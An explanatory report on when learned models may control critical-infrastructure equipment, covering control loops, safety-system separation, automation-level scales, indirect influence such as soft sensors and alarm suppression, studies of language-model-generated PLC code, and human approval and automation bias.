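# When a learned model may control equipment in critical infrastructure: authority, evidence and operating rules

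## How infrastructure is controlled, and where a learned model enters

Power grids, waterworks, gas networks and chemical plants run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of it runs automatically. Controllers start a pump when a tank runs low, for example, and a control-room operator, the person on shift who watches and runs the process, steps in when something looks wrong. Operating companies, the organisations that own or run the infrastructure and are responsible for its safety, increasingly add learned models to this equipment. A learned model is software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Some learned models forecast demand, some flag failing bearings, and a few control equipment. Deciding whether to allow that last use, and on what terms, depends on engineering that is much older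 than the models.

### The control loop

A tank on a hill supplies a town with water, and a pump fills it from below. A sensor in the tank measures the depth. The pump's variable-speed drive is the actuator, the device that turns a command into a physical change. The water company wants the level to stay at 4.0 metres, which is the set point. A controller subtracts the measured level from the set point to get the error, then uses it to adjust the pump's speed. The level changes, the sensor takes a new reading, and the controller repeats the calculation. Engineers call this cycle a control loop.

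Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, set out the rule that conventional controllers follow:

m(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

Here e is the error, m is the command to the actuator, and the three K's are constants that an engineer chooses. The first term responds to the error now, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Simulations had shown that the first two terms gave adequate control, and that the third made a digital controller too sensitive to noise. A computer that takes readings at intervals needs only the change in the command at each reading:

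Δmₙ = A·eₙ + B·eₙ₋₁

The constants A and B follow from Kp, Ki and the time between readings. Suppose that for the tank A is 21 and B is −20, in percentage points of pump speed per metre of error. If the level was 5 cm low at the last reading and is 10 cm low now, the change is 21 × 0.10 − 20 × 0.05 = 1.1, so the pump speeds up by 1.1 percentage points. Anyone can check that sum by hand and work out in advance what the controller will do at any other level, which is what engineers mean by a fixed control law.

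### From the pump to the head office

At the pumping station, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, runs the loop. A supervisory system gathers readings from many PLCs and sends them new set points. Water and power companies usually call theirs SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition, while refineries and chemical plants tend to have a distributed control system. The operator in the control room sees the tank on the supervisory system's screens and can change the set point or take over the pump by hand.

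Engineers commonly sort this equipment using the Purdue Model, which numbers levels from 0 for the machinery to 5 for the corporate network. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, used the model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI is already used or might be used. The table shows their examples alongside the tank example.

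| Purdue level | Equipment | In the tank example | Uses of learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump drive | A source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC that runs the loop | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing, or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | The screen that shows the tank, and the set-point entry | Early warning of equipment faults |
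| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management systems | The record of past levels and flows | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Billing, planning, energy purchasing | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of exported plant data |

According to the agencies, predictive models mostly sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Forecasting and detection are the most common uses. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning at the grid operator, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas. One forecasts state of charge and large flexible loads, the other detects anomalies in market prices, and neither directly controls grid equipment.

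A model's level is a poor guide to its influence, though. Suppose a demand forecaster runs on a level 3 server, and a scheduling program uses its forecast to calculate a new set point of 4.6 metres and writes it to the PLC. The forecaster now influences the pump from three levels up. Unless someone has built in a check, the PLC acts on the set point the same way whether an operator or a program entered it.

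Timing is another reason to have a model adjust only set points. Kloch and Schoeffler reported general agreement on reading flows every second, pressures every five seconds and temperatures every ten. Set points can change far more slowly, over minutes or hours. The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. A model that only adjusts set points largely avoids this problem because the conventional controller beneath it still makes the fast adjustments.

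### Why the safety system stands apart

Sensors can stick, and if the tank's gauge sticks at 3.8 metres, the measured error stays at 0.2 metres. The control law above then adds another 0.2 percentage points of pump speed at every reading until the pump runs at full speed. The tank overflows while the operator's screen still shows the level as slightly low. The loop can't detect the fault because the gauge is its only source of information about the water.

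Engineers therefore add a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. For the tank, this could be a separate switch at 4.8 metres that cuts power to the pump whatever the controller commands. Engineers call such a forced stop a trip. They grade safety functions using four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a function may fail dangerously.

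Two reservoirs overflowed within a week of each other in December 2005, and together they show why the separation matters and how easily a company can lose it. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, Tank 912 was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December. The tank had a gauge for the staff and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically, according to the official British report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable. The board that investigated the accident later called for independent, automatic overflow prevention in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*.

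The other case is a much larger version of the running example. The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumped water up to a reservoir that held 5.67 billion litres. The reservoir had no spillway, as the engineering firm RIZZO noted in its investigation, so preventing an overflow depended entirely on the level instruments. On 14 December 2005 the water went over the top of the dike, which then failed. *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History* reports that the last pump kept running for six or seven minutes after the overflow began.

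RIZZO's reasoning about the instruments illustrates the principle of separation. One set measured the water level for daily operation, and a separate set of probes was meant to stop the pumps before an overflow. According to RIZZO, failure of the operating set might have caused operational trouble but no significant danger to the dam, provided that the protective probes worked. Those probes should have stopped the pumps whenever the water came within two feet of the top of the wall. Water Power Magazine reported that the state utility regulator's staff found that the probes were too high to be effective and that the company had known for over two months that its level sensors had broken loose.

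Both sites nominally had the second layer. A protective device that rarely acts can stop working without anyone noticing in daily operation, so independence requires continual testing as well as a second set of wires. The case for independence is stronger when the ordinary controller becomes less predictable. Companies also constantly tune and improve their control software, and a trip that shares none of that software does not need to be re-examined after every improvement.

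### What a learned model changes

Suppose the water company trains a model on three years of tank levels, weather and electricity prices, and has it choose the set point for each hour. ERCOT's paper describes the usual ways to train such a model. In supervised learning, engineers give the software past inputs with the right outputs, and it fits a mapping from one to the other. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, in a simulator or on real equipment, and receives a numerical reward or penalty for each, until it settles on actions that collect a high total. With either method, thousands or millions of fitted numbers may replace the two constants A and B, and no engineer has written a rule to fill the tank higher when the night tariff is low.

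The fit holds for conditions like those in the data. The three years of records may include nothing like a burst main or a new housing estate that doubles evening demand. The fixed law still pushes in the right direction in such cases, because a low level gives a positive error and a lasting error increases pumping. It can respond badly, and a badly tuned loop can swing up and down, but an engineer can calculate when that will happen. The learned model is not guaranteed to push in the right direction unless its designers have built in that guarantee. Conditions also move away from the data gradually. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this model drift and note that changes to the production process can cause it.

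Learned models are also harder to inspect. ERCOT describes deep learning systems as "black boxes" and expects power engineers to hesitate before trusting recommendations whose reasoning they cannot follow. Research on explainable AI tries to give reasons for individual outputs, for instance by estimating how much each input contributed, but the agencies regard it as an open question whether such techniques are adequate for OT. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* emphasizes better operator interfaces, so that people can validate what a model produces. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because their builders usually include some randomness.

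Retraining is perhaps the least familiar change for a plant engineer. Raising A from 21 to 22 changes the pump's response by an amount anyone can calculate beforehand. Retraining the set-point model on last month's data may correct its errors on summer evenings but also unintentionally change its behaviour on winter mornings. Engineers then can't rely on earlier test results to describe how the retrained model behaves.

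Industrial plants have used learned models since at least the 1990s. *Gulf Coast refinery increases product recovery with neural networks* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1999) reported that BP-Amoco's Texas City refinery had run a neural-network system in its crude distillation unit since 1996, and that the company put the savings at more than $500,000 a year. Control engineers were fitting equations to plant records decades earlier. In *How To Plan Computer Control*, Phister (1959) described choosing "an arbitrary equation" and fitting it to operating data as closely as possible, and he warned that some factors that matter go unmeasured because nobody suspects them. Read strictly, the definition of a learned model would include his equations, but they were short enough to read, and he paired them with explicit limits, such as a maximum pressure for a reactor.

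### From operator guide to closed loop, 1959 to 1962

Phister's generation also had to decide whether a computer should advise the operator or move the equipment. In early 1956, engineers from DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs linked a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer calculated yields and losses from about ten measurements while the process ran. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control Concepts*, called such results "operating guides", which the operator read and used to reset the controllers by hand. Freilich thought this arrangement had a safety advantage because the plant carried on as before if the computer failed, and a person still handled unusual situations.

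The argument for removing the person from the routine was that conditions changed quickly and in many combinations. Raw materials, weather and equipment condition could change several times a day, sometimes by the minute, and Phister argued that a printed table of guides covering every combination would be too cumbersome to use. He had a commercial interest in this conclusion because he was director of engineering at the company that sold the RW-300 control computer. Sun Oil, a prospective user, doubted that most processes needed a permanent computer. It planned to use one experimentally to find the best form of control, then install the simplest mechanism that could provide it.

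Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, closed the loop with an RW-300 on 15 March 1959, according to *Your Letters*, from ISA, a professional society for automation. *Your Letters* describes it as the first such installation in the petroleum and chemical industry and says it ran a catalytic isomerisation unit, whereas the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* names a polymerisation process. The year is not in dispute, and Freilich's article of July 1959 already listed Port Arthur among the plants in automatic operation. Freilich added that some of the installations then guiding operators could position set points themselves once "operating confidence" existed, but he did not say how much confidence was enough or who should judge it.

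In these systems the computer changed only the set points, and conventional controllers still worked the valves. In *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer recalled entering the control room of a mill run by an IBM 1800, a later machine of the same kind, and being "a bit spooked" to see the controllers' knobs turning by themselves. This arrangement made computer failures manageable. Phister wanted auxiliary devices to switch the computer off under specified abnormal conditions and hold every set point at its last value while the operator took over. He expected such shutdowns every couple of months or so, rarely enough that operators would need continuing practice in running the plant without the computer.

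Direct digital control removed the separate controllers and let the computer command the actuators. ICI ran a Ferranti Argus 200 this way at its ammonia-soda works in Fleetwood, England, from 1962 to 1969. The Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* describes it as "said to be" the world's first such system for an industrial process. The Computer History Museum also dates a trial at a Monsanto ethylene plant to 1962. It places the plant in Louisiana, while Kloch and Schoeffler place it in Texas City. In the trial, ten loops on a distillation column responded at least as well as they had under conventional controllers.

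When a computer replaced separate analog controllers, a single failure could shut down the whole process instead of one loop. Kloch and Schoeffler reported that prospective users wanted the computer to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. To meet that demand, they reported, existing machines would have to become roughly ten times more reliable. Their design checked every measurement against allowable limits before calculating anything. If a reading fell outside those limits, the computer sounded an alarm and returned control to the operator.

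## When advice becomes control

DuPont's calculations at Niagara Falls affected the plant only when an operator reset the controllers by hand, while Texaco's computer at Port Arthur changed the set points itself. Many current systems fit neither pattern. For example, a forecast can feed a program that sends commands, or a model can hide an alarm that would have led someone to stop a pump. Operating companies need a gating rule, a written rule that states when, within what limits and on whose authority a model's output may change how equipment operates. To write one, they first need a definition of influence that includes these indirect routes.

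### What counts as influence

A learned model influences equipment if a different output from it could lead to a different command to an actuator, a different set point or different control logic, while everything else stays the same. "Everything else" includes the state of the plant, the people on shift and their instructions. In symbols, let m be the model's output, x everything else, and u(m, x) the commands, set points and logic that result. The model has influence if

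u(m, x) ≠ u(m′, x)

for two outputs m and m′ that it could produce and some realistic x. Silence counts as an output. A model that could have raised a warning and did not may have changed what happened next.

Shadow mode, in which the model runs on live data and its outputs are recorded but have no effect, rightly does not count as control under this test. It starts to count if someone displays the outputs in the control room, because an operator may act on them.

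The definition is broad enough to cover a demand forecast on a wall display, since an operator who reads the forecast may fill the tank earlier. A company could fairly object to this, but the ladder below sorts degrees of influence by what has to happen before the pump in the water-tank example responds.

| Rung | In the tank example | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The screen shows tonight's expected demand | The operator decides what to do, then does it |
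| Recommendation | The screen shows "raise set point to 4.6 m" | The operator types in the number |
| One-click acceptance | 4.6 m is already in the entry box | The operator clicks "accept" |
| Action unless vetoed | The change takes effect in ten minutes | Nobody presses "cancel" |
| Set points within limits | The model writes any value from 3.5 to 4.5 m | The value passes the limit check |
| Direct actuator commands | The model sets the pump's speed | The drive receives the command |
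| Changes to the control logic | The model changes A and B, or rewrites the PLC program | The new logic goes into the PLC |

The first three rungs are advisory mode, in which the model shows a recommendation and a person must act for anything physical to change. In closed-loop control, which begins with the veto, the output changes equipment or set points without a person acting on each output. If the operator is on the telephone and does not veto a change, the set point moves, whereas it would have stayed where it was if the change needed a click.

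A model that drafts new logic for a programmable logic controller (PLC) is in closed-loop control if it also loads that logic into the PLC. If an engineer installs the draft instead, the engineer has acted on the model's output. In both cases, the new logic then runs without anyone approving each command.

### What the published scales capture

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the best-known scale of automation while studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. At level 1 the person does the work. The computer offers options at level 2, narrows them down at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person stops it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts without waiting, then reports to the person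 always (level 7), only on request (level 8), or only when its program selects something to report (level 9). At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

The scale separates approval from veto, a distinction many later descriptions blur, and it accounts for the operator's knowledge of what happened. But it describes one decision at a time, between one person and one computer, so it doesn't naturally fit a model that supplies a number to another program. Its levels also don't reflect the consequences of an action. A level 7 system could be adjusting a fan or opening a breaker. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

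*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a demand forecaster scores high on analysis and may score zero on the other three. Separate levels are useful for infrastructure because they show where a model sits in a chain that other software completes. An assessor still has to look at the whole chain. If a conventional program automatically chooses and carries out the action, the forecaster's zero for action is weak evidence of how much it affects the plant.

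The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets out "notional" levels of AI use in commercial nuclear activities. Level 0 means no AI, and level 1 covers optimisation or guidance that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At level 2, algorithms make recommendations that could affect them, and a human vets the recommendations and carries them out. At level 3, the algorithm decides and operates under human oversight, and at level 4 it does so without relying on human oversight or intervention. According to the plan, higher levels may require greater regulatory scrutiny.

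The three scales line up only roughly with the ladder:

| Rung | Sheridan and Verplank | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 | 1, if safety, security and control are unaffected |
| Recommendation | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| One-click acceptance | 5 | 2, if the operator really vets the output |
| Action unless vetoed | 6 | 3 |
| Set points within limits | 7 to 10 | 3 or 4 |
| Direct actuator commands | 7 to 10 | 3 or 4 |
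| Changes to the control logic | No clear place | 4 includes "intelligent adaptation" |

The NRC's levels usefully mention consequences, but nobody can assign level 1 without already knowing that the output won't affect control, which is the point in dispute when the route is indirect. A footnote in the plan causes a similar difficulty. It defines automation as action according to prescriptive rules, such as a reactor protection system that acts when a measurement passes a limit, and autonomy as a system in which training determines both the action and when it occurs. If a learned model estimates the measurement and a fixed rule compares the estimate with the limit, training affects when the rule acts but the action itself is prescribed, so the arrangement fits neither definition.

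These were early categories, and the NRC has continued to work on AI since. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, mainly concerns the agency's own use of AI, but in September 2026 the NRC held a public workshop that covered regulatory and technical considerations for AI across the nuclear sector.

A company should be careful about using a system's automation level to predict how well its operators will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human-factors models were of little use in predicting performance. The scales are still useful as vocabulary, but they give little support to a claim that operators will catch errors because a system is at level 5 rather than level 6.

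### Two questions that decide a case

A company deciding how strictly to govern a model mostly needs to know two things: what must happen between the model's output and the movement of equipment, and how much harm the output can cause before anyone can intervene. This is true whichever scale the company prefers.

A step between the model's output and the equipment should count as a check only if it could stop a bad output. An operator's click to approve a recommendation counts if the operator has the time, information and authority to refuse. It counts for much less if the operator has only ten seconds to decide, or has accepted the last two hundred recommendations and now clicks out of habit. Software checks need the same scrutiny. Checking that a set point is a number between 0 and 10 metres can stop a typing error, but it won't stop a value within that range that causes an overflow.

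The second answer depends on speed. If a bad output moves the process at a rate r, the movement before a correction takes effect is roughly

r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

unless a protective device stops it sooner. Suppose the pump at full speed raises the tank by 0.2 metres an hour. The operator checks the level every hour and takes ten minutes to respond. In the worst case the pump runs for 70 minutes and the level rises by about 0.23 metres, from 4.0 to 4.23, well short of the switch at 4.8. Direct control of this pump's speed sits near the top of the ladder and could still be fairly safe. A recommendation to open a circuit breaker sits near the bottom, yet once the operator clicks, the customers behind the breaker may lose power in a fraction of a second. Closing it again does not undo what the outage has already done to a hospital or a furnace.

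This harm is hard to estimate from the model's normal behaviour, because a learned model may produce an output unlike any its engineers have seen. It is safer to calculate the harm from the worst output that the surrounding equipment would accept. For a model that may write set points from 3.5 to 4.5 metres, that means assuming it writes whichever end of the range does more damage, at the worst time of day, and keeps doing so until someone notices.

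Neither human involvement nor potential harm is a sufficient test alone. A rule based only on human involvement would restrict a slow, tightly limited fan controller but allow the breaker recommendation. Under a rule based only on harm, an engineer's week of testing would count the same as a hurried click. Legal categories, such as "safety component" in the EU AI Act, can differ from both tests.

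### Indirect routes to the equipment

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes possible uses of generative models in transmission grid control rooms, including energy forecasting, alarm processing and estimating the state of the grid where measurements are sparse. A model can do all of these without sending commands to equipment, but its output can still affect what the equipment does.

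In automatic dispatch, a program uses a load forecast to tell power stations how much to generate. If a learned model supplies the forecast and nobody approves it, this is closed-loop control, even though the model only predicts and the dispatch program may be entirely conventional. If the program schedules 1,000 megawatts to match the forecast and customers use 1,050, generators held in reserve have to supply the other 50. A shortage remains if the actual load exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve that can respond in time. With 300 megawatts of such reserve, a forecast that is 50 too low adds cost, while one that is 400 too low leaves 100 megawatts of demand unserved unless something else makes up the difference.

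Whether a forecast amounts to control also depends on its lead time. An error in a five-minute-ahead forecast can be corrected by the next forecast five minutes later. An error in a day-ahead forecast may leave a slow-starting power station switched off, but staff have hours to compare the forecast with others. ERCOT states that its machine-learning forecasts do not directly control grid equipment, but a full assessment also requires tracing which programs read the forecasts.

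A learned "soft sensor" is closer still to the equipment. It estimates a quantity that is slow, costly or impossible to measure, such as the composition of a liquid inside a distillation column, from temperatures and pressures that are easy to measure. A conventional controller then treats the estimate as a reading. Suppose the water company replaces the tank's gauge with a soft sensor that calculates the level from flows, and that its estimate is wrong by a constant amount b. The controller brings the estimated level to the set point, so the real level settles at

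real level = set point − b

If the estimate is 0.3 metres too low, b is −0.3 and the water settles at 4.3 metres while the screen shows 4.0. The controller works correctly but on a false reading, as it did with the stuck gauge. A soft sensor like this has about as much control over the pump as a model that commands the pump directly, and the operator is less likely to notice a fault if the screen has no other source of level readings.

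Alarm software affects what operators notice. Choi and colleagues report that the US has about 140 transmission control centres, including backups, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. In a disturbance, operators may face far more alarms than they can read, and an important one at the bottom of a long list may effectively be invisible, so there is a strong case for a model that sorts them. Ranking keeps every alarm available to an operator who has time to scroll down, whereas suppression removes that chance. If an operator would have stopped a pump on seeing a high-level alarm, and the model hides that alarm, its output has kept the pump running without giving anyone an opportunity to object. Suppressing such alarms should therefore be classed as closed-loop control, even though the model has not moved any equipment.

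Suppose the water company inspects its pump bearings every month, then installs a model that flags failing bearings from vibration readings. If the monthly inspections continue, the model can only add repairs, and the absence of a flag changes little. If the company cancels the inspections and sends a mechanic only when the model raises a flag, then on days without one, nobody has anything to act on and the pump keeps running. Cancelling the inspections gives the model more control, even if the software and vibration sensors are the same in both arrangements.

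Two principles listed by PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, apply here. Automation "should never perform or fail silently", and designers must assume operators will come to rely on reliable automation. Without a message, a mechanic can't tell whether the model has checked a bearing and found it sound or its data feed stopped in March. A dated message saying "checked, no fault found" would at least distinguish the two. It would not reveal a wrong assessment, so the harm still depends on how long a bearing can deteriorate before a separate inspection or a temperature trip catches it.

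### Language models that write control code

A language model can also affect a plant by drafting the program that runs in its PLCs. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language, the model writes the program in Structured Text, a standard PLC programming language, and the engineer reviews and installs it. The PLC then runs the program in a repeating cycle called a scan, reading inputs, executing the logic and updating outputs, without anyone approving the individual commands.

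This arrangement has some advantages over a learned model in the loop. The finished program is fixed, so engineers can read and test it, and retraining the language model does not change it. These advantages depend on the review, and *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) cautions that generated PLC code is often difficult to interpret, which hinders ordinary verification. Two studies from October 2026 used different methods to measure how often the drafts are wrong, which affects how much the review has to catch.

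Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, gave eight language models 301 Structured Text tasks. They ran each generated program beside a reference program with the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. On a single attempt, 84.9% of the programs compiled, meaning that the software tools could build them, but only 74.6% matched the reference throughout. The best model, GPT-5.5, matched on 84.4%. The share of programs that matched fell from 87.2% where the reference program had 20 lines or fewer to 48.6% where it had more than 80.

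Some of the faults were brief. In one task, a program had to shift four bits by one place, so that 1111 became 0111. GPT-4o's program assigned the bits in the wrong order, so the new value spread through all four at once and gave 0000. Two scans later, a reset made the outputs correct again, but if one of those bits had been the command to a valve, the valve might have begun to move. A tester who looked only at the end of the run would have passed the program. Across 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

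A reference program can't show whether a machine completes its job, however. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore connected generated programs to simulated conveyors, lifts and grippers, whose sensor readings depended on what the program had just done. They wrote 100 tasks and ran each program under several permitted conditions, such as slower equipment, for 473 cases in all. Easy tasks involved one basic function, and hard ones involved independent jobs that shared equipment. Six models each attempted every task three times, without tools or a chance to revise.

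GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.0% of easy cases, 84.1% of medium cases and 24.5% of hard ones. The study counted breaches of safety constraints separately, because a program can complete its task and still make a prohibited movement along the way. Among GPT-5.5's cases that ran, 65.1% of those on hard motion-control tasks and 32.2% of those on hard material-handling tasks included at least one breach. Of its cases that passed a preliminary check of the programs' format and connections, 37.3% later failed the task or broke a safety constraint. That check did not include compilation or formal verification, so the figure doesn't show how many errors a thorough review would miss.

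More automatic checking helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues had models write several candidate programs, repair compilation errors and choose among the candidates using tests that the same model had written beforehand. The share that matched the reference rose from 74.6% to 83.3%. Kim and colleagues tried adapted versions of four published generate-and-check systems with GPT-5.5 and found no consistent improvement in the simulated plant. One result suggests that this is because the checks can repeat the program's mistake. A program and its automatically generated checks both required a receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before the machine let go. The receiver could only confirm after the machine had let go, so the program passed its checks and then waited forever.

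*SemaPLC* (2026) presents an open-source tool from the manufacturer Midea that delivers code only after verifying it. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the tool with GPT-4o, an older model. Six of the 75 programs that the reconstruction accepted failed their evaluation, and it rejected 42 that passed. One reconstruction with one model is weak evidence about the tool itself, but an engineer would be unwise to treat acceptance by such a tool as a substitute for review.

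Both studies measured unreviewed drafts. The failure rate should be lower after a competent engineer has worked on them, but neither study measured by how much. Kim and colleagues had not compared their simulated equipment with physical machines, and their tasks came from manufacturing, not from waterworks or power grids. The numbers will also date quickly. On the two groups of easy tasks combined, GPT-4o succeeded in about 9% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 84%. The drop on hard tasks may last longer, since all the newer models in the study showed it. A pumping station in which several pumps share one main has the same kind of dependency between jobs as the hard tasks.

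A reviewer has to look for timing faults like the one in Kim and colleagues' gripper example. The generated program tells the gripper to close, waits a fixed time, then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, so a reader could easily approve them. But if the gripper closes slowly, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. An engineer who tests the program only with a fast gripper will see it work every time and install it.

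## Human approval of each action

The most common gating rule requires a person to approve each action before the equipment carries it out. The water company's model may propose a set point of 4.6 metres at any hour, but the pump keeps running as before until the operator accepts it. A company can write the rule in one line and adopt it without understanding how the model works, which probably explains much of its appeal. Legislators in California have introduced bills that would require such approval.

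### The case for approval

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, made the main case for human approval in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. The paper distinguished three modes of use: active control, in which the software acts on the grid itself; co-pilot, in which it works alongside the operator; and decision support, in which it supplies information for the operator's own decision. NERC held that the operator should have the final input. It also warned about operators who habitually press "OK", so it evidently did not treat a click as proof that someone had made a decision.

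Operators know things that are missing from a model's data. For example, a repair crew may have phoned to say that it is working beside the pump. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator exercises with staff from four American utilities. One remark was "We don't like our 230 to go above 241 kV", a local preference about the voltage on 230-kilovolt equipment. Another was that restoring power would go faster with a line from Bonneville, a neighbouring power agency. Engineers could give a model the voltage limit, but only if someone had told them about it.

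Approval also establishes who made each decision. Choi and colleagues note that reliability coordinators in the United States have ultimate authority over the grid's reliability and stability, but they probably could not exercise that authority over a breaker that software had already opened. A log of approvals records who approved each action and when, although it can also make the approver an easy person to blame.

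The third argument is that operators who work through each decision keep the skill to run the plant when the model is switched off. Phister was already worried in 1959 about operators losing this skill. Replacements may be hard to hire. NERC's *RISC ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) lists the shortage of skilled workers among the risks to the grid. But the argument only holds if operators do work through the decisions, because reading the model's answer and agreeing with it is weak practice for producing their own.

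NERC does not seem to have replaced its 2024 position. Its 2025 risk report discusses AI mainly as a source of electricity demand from data centres, and a NERC summit listed the security impact of using AI to operate the grid as a matter to consider. SAFERai.power is more relevant. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, has launched this project with more than 25 founding members, including NERC. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the project will produce a framework of failure modes, autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use. A framework with several autonomy levels could eventually allow uses in which nobody approves each action.

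### What approval needs in order to work

An approver needs time, independent information, competence and the freedom to refuse, and any three of these don't help much without the fourth.

Operators have the least time to check a model's advice when that advice is most valuable. ERCOT, for example, expects machine learning to help its operators make faster decisions "during critical moments". To test whether operators would have enough time, a company can use a simulator to measure how long a competent operator takes to reach an answer without the model, then compare that with the time available before the answer stops being useful.

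An operator needs independent information to catch a fault like the stuck gauge. The model recommends more pumping, and the operator, who sees the same false reading, reasonably agrees. A second gauge would expose the fault, as would comparing the water pumped in with the water drawn out. An explanation from the model wouldn't, because it would be based on the same false reading.

Competence includes knowing how the model tends to fail. Choi and colleagues call human oversight crucial, yet they also expect generative AI to make utilities less reliant on AI experts. If both are right, the operator may be the only person on shift in a position to doubt the model. Fallon's team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has designed AI literacy training in which operators can sort and annotate examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly. The team also plans to log which displays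 operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The score for how closely an operator's steps match the ideal sequence is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of steps that appear in both sequences, FP the number of extra steps the operator took, and FN the number the operator left out. If the ideal sequence has five displays and the operator opens four of them plus one irrelevant one, the score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. A company could log its approvers' steps in the same way to find out whether they look at anything besides the recommendation before accepting it.

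How free operators are to refuse an action depends on how much work refusing takes. If accepting takes one click, but refusing takes a written justification and a call to the shift manager, the company is showing operators that it prefers them to accept. Operators also need an alternative to the model's action. For the tank this is simple, because the conventional controller can keep holding the old set point. In a plant that has come to depend on hourly changes from the model, an operator who refuses one has to work out a replacement by hand.

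### The evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

The best-known experiment is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator through eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They steered continuously with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six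 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew the aid was imperfect and the gauges were always right.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
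| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors well. Participants estimated that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Warning operators that a model makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such errors.

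The group with the aid did better overall, giving 11.2 more correct responses on the ordinary events and 6.2 fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. The aid was worth having if all events matter equally, but not if an error on one of those twelve does more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary error. This break-even figure is rough, partly because the experimenters counted any response to the six silent events, right or wrong, as noticing.

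The break-even point rises steeply as the aid becomes more reliable. If people behaved the same way with an aid that failed on one event in 1,000, an error on a failed event would have to do nearly 250 times as much harm as an ordinary error before the aid did more harm than good. A flooded street could be that much worse than a slightly late pump adjustment, so whether approval is good enough depends heavily on the worst action the approver could let through.

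Control-room operators would probably do better than these students, because they are trained, usually have more than the ten seconds that a gauge stayed in its red zone, and face real consequences. But professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern airliners in scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be held accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made afterwards and the difference may simply reflect how careful they already were. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there, so an operator's sincere statement after an incident that the readings had agreed with the model is weak evidence that they did.

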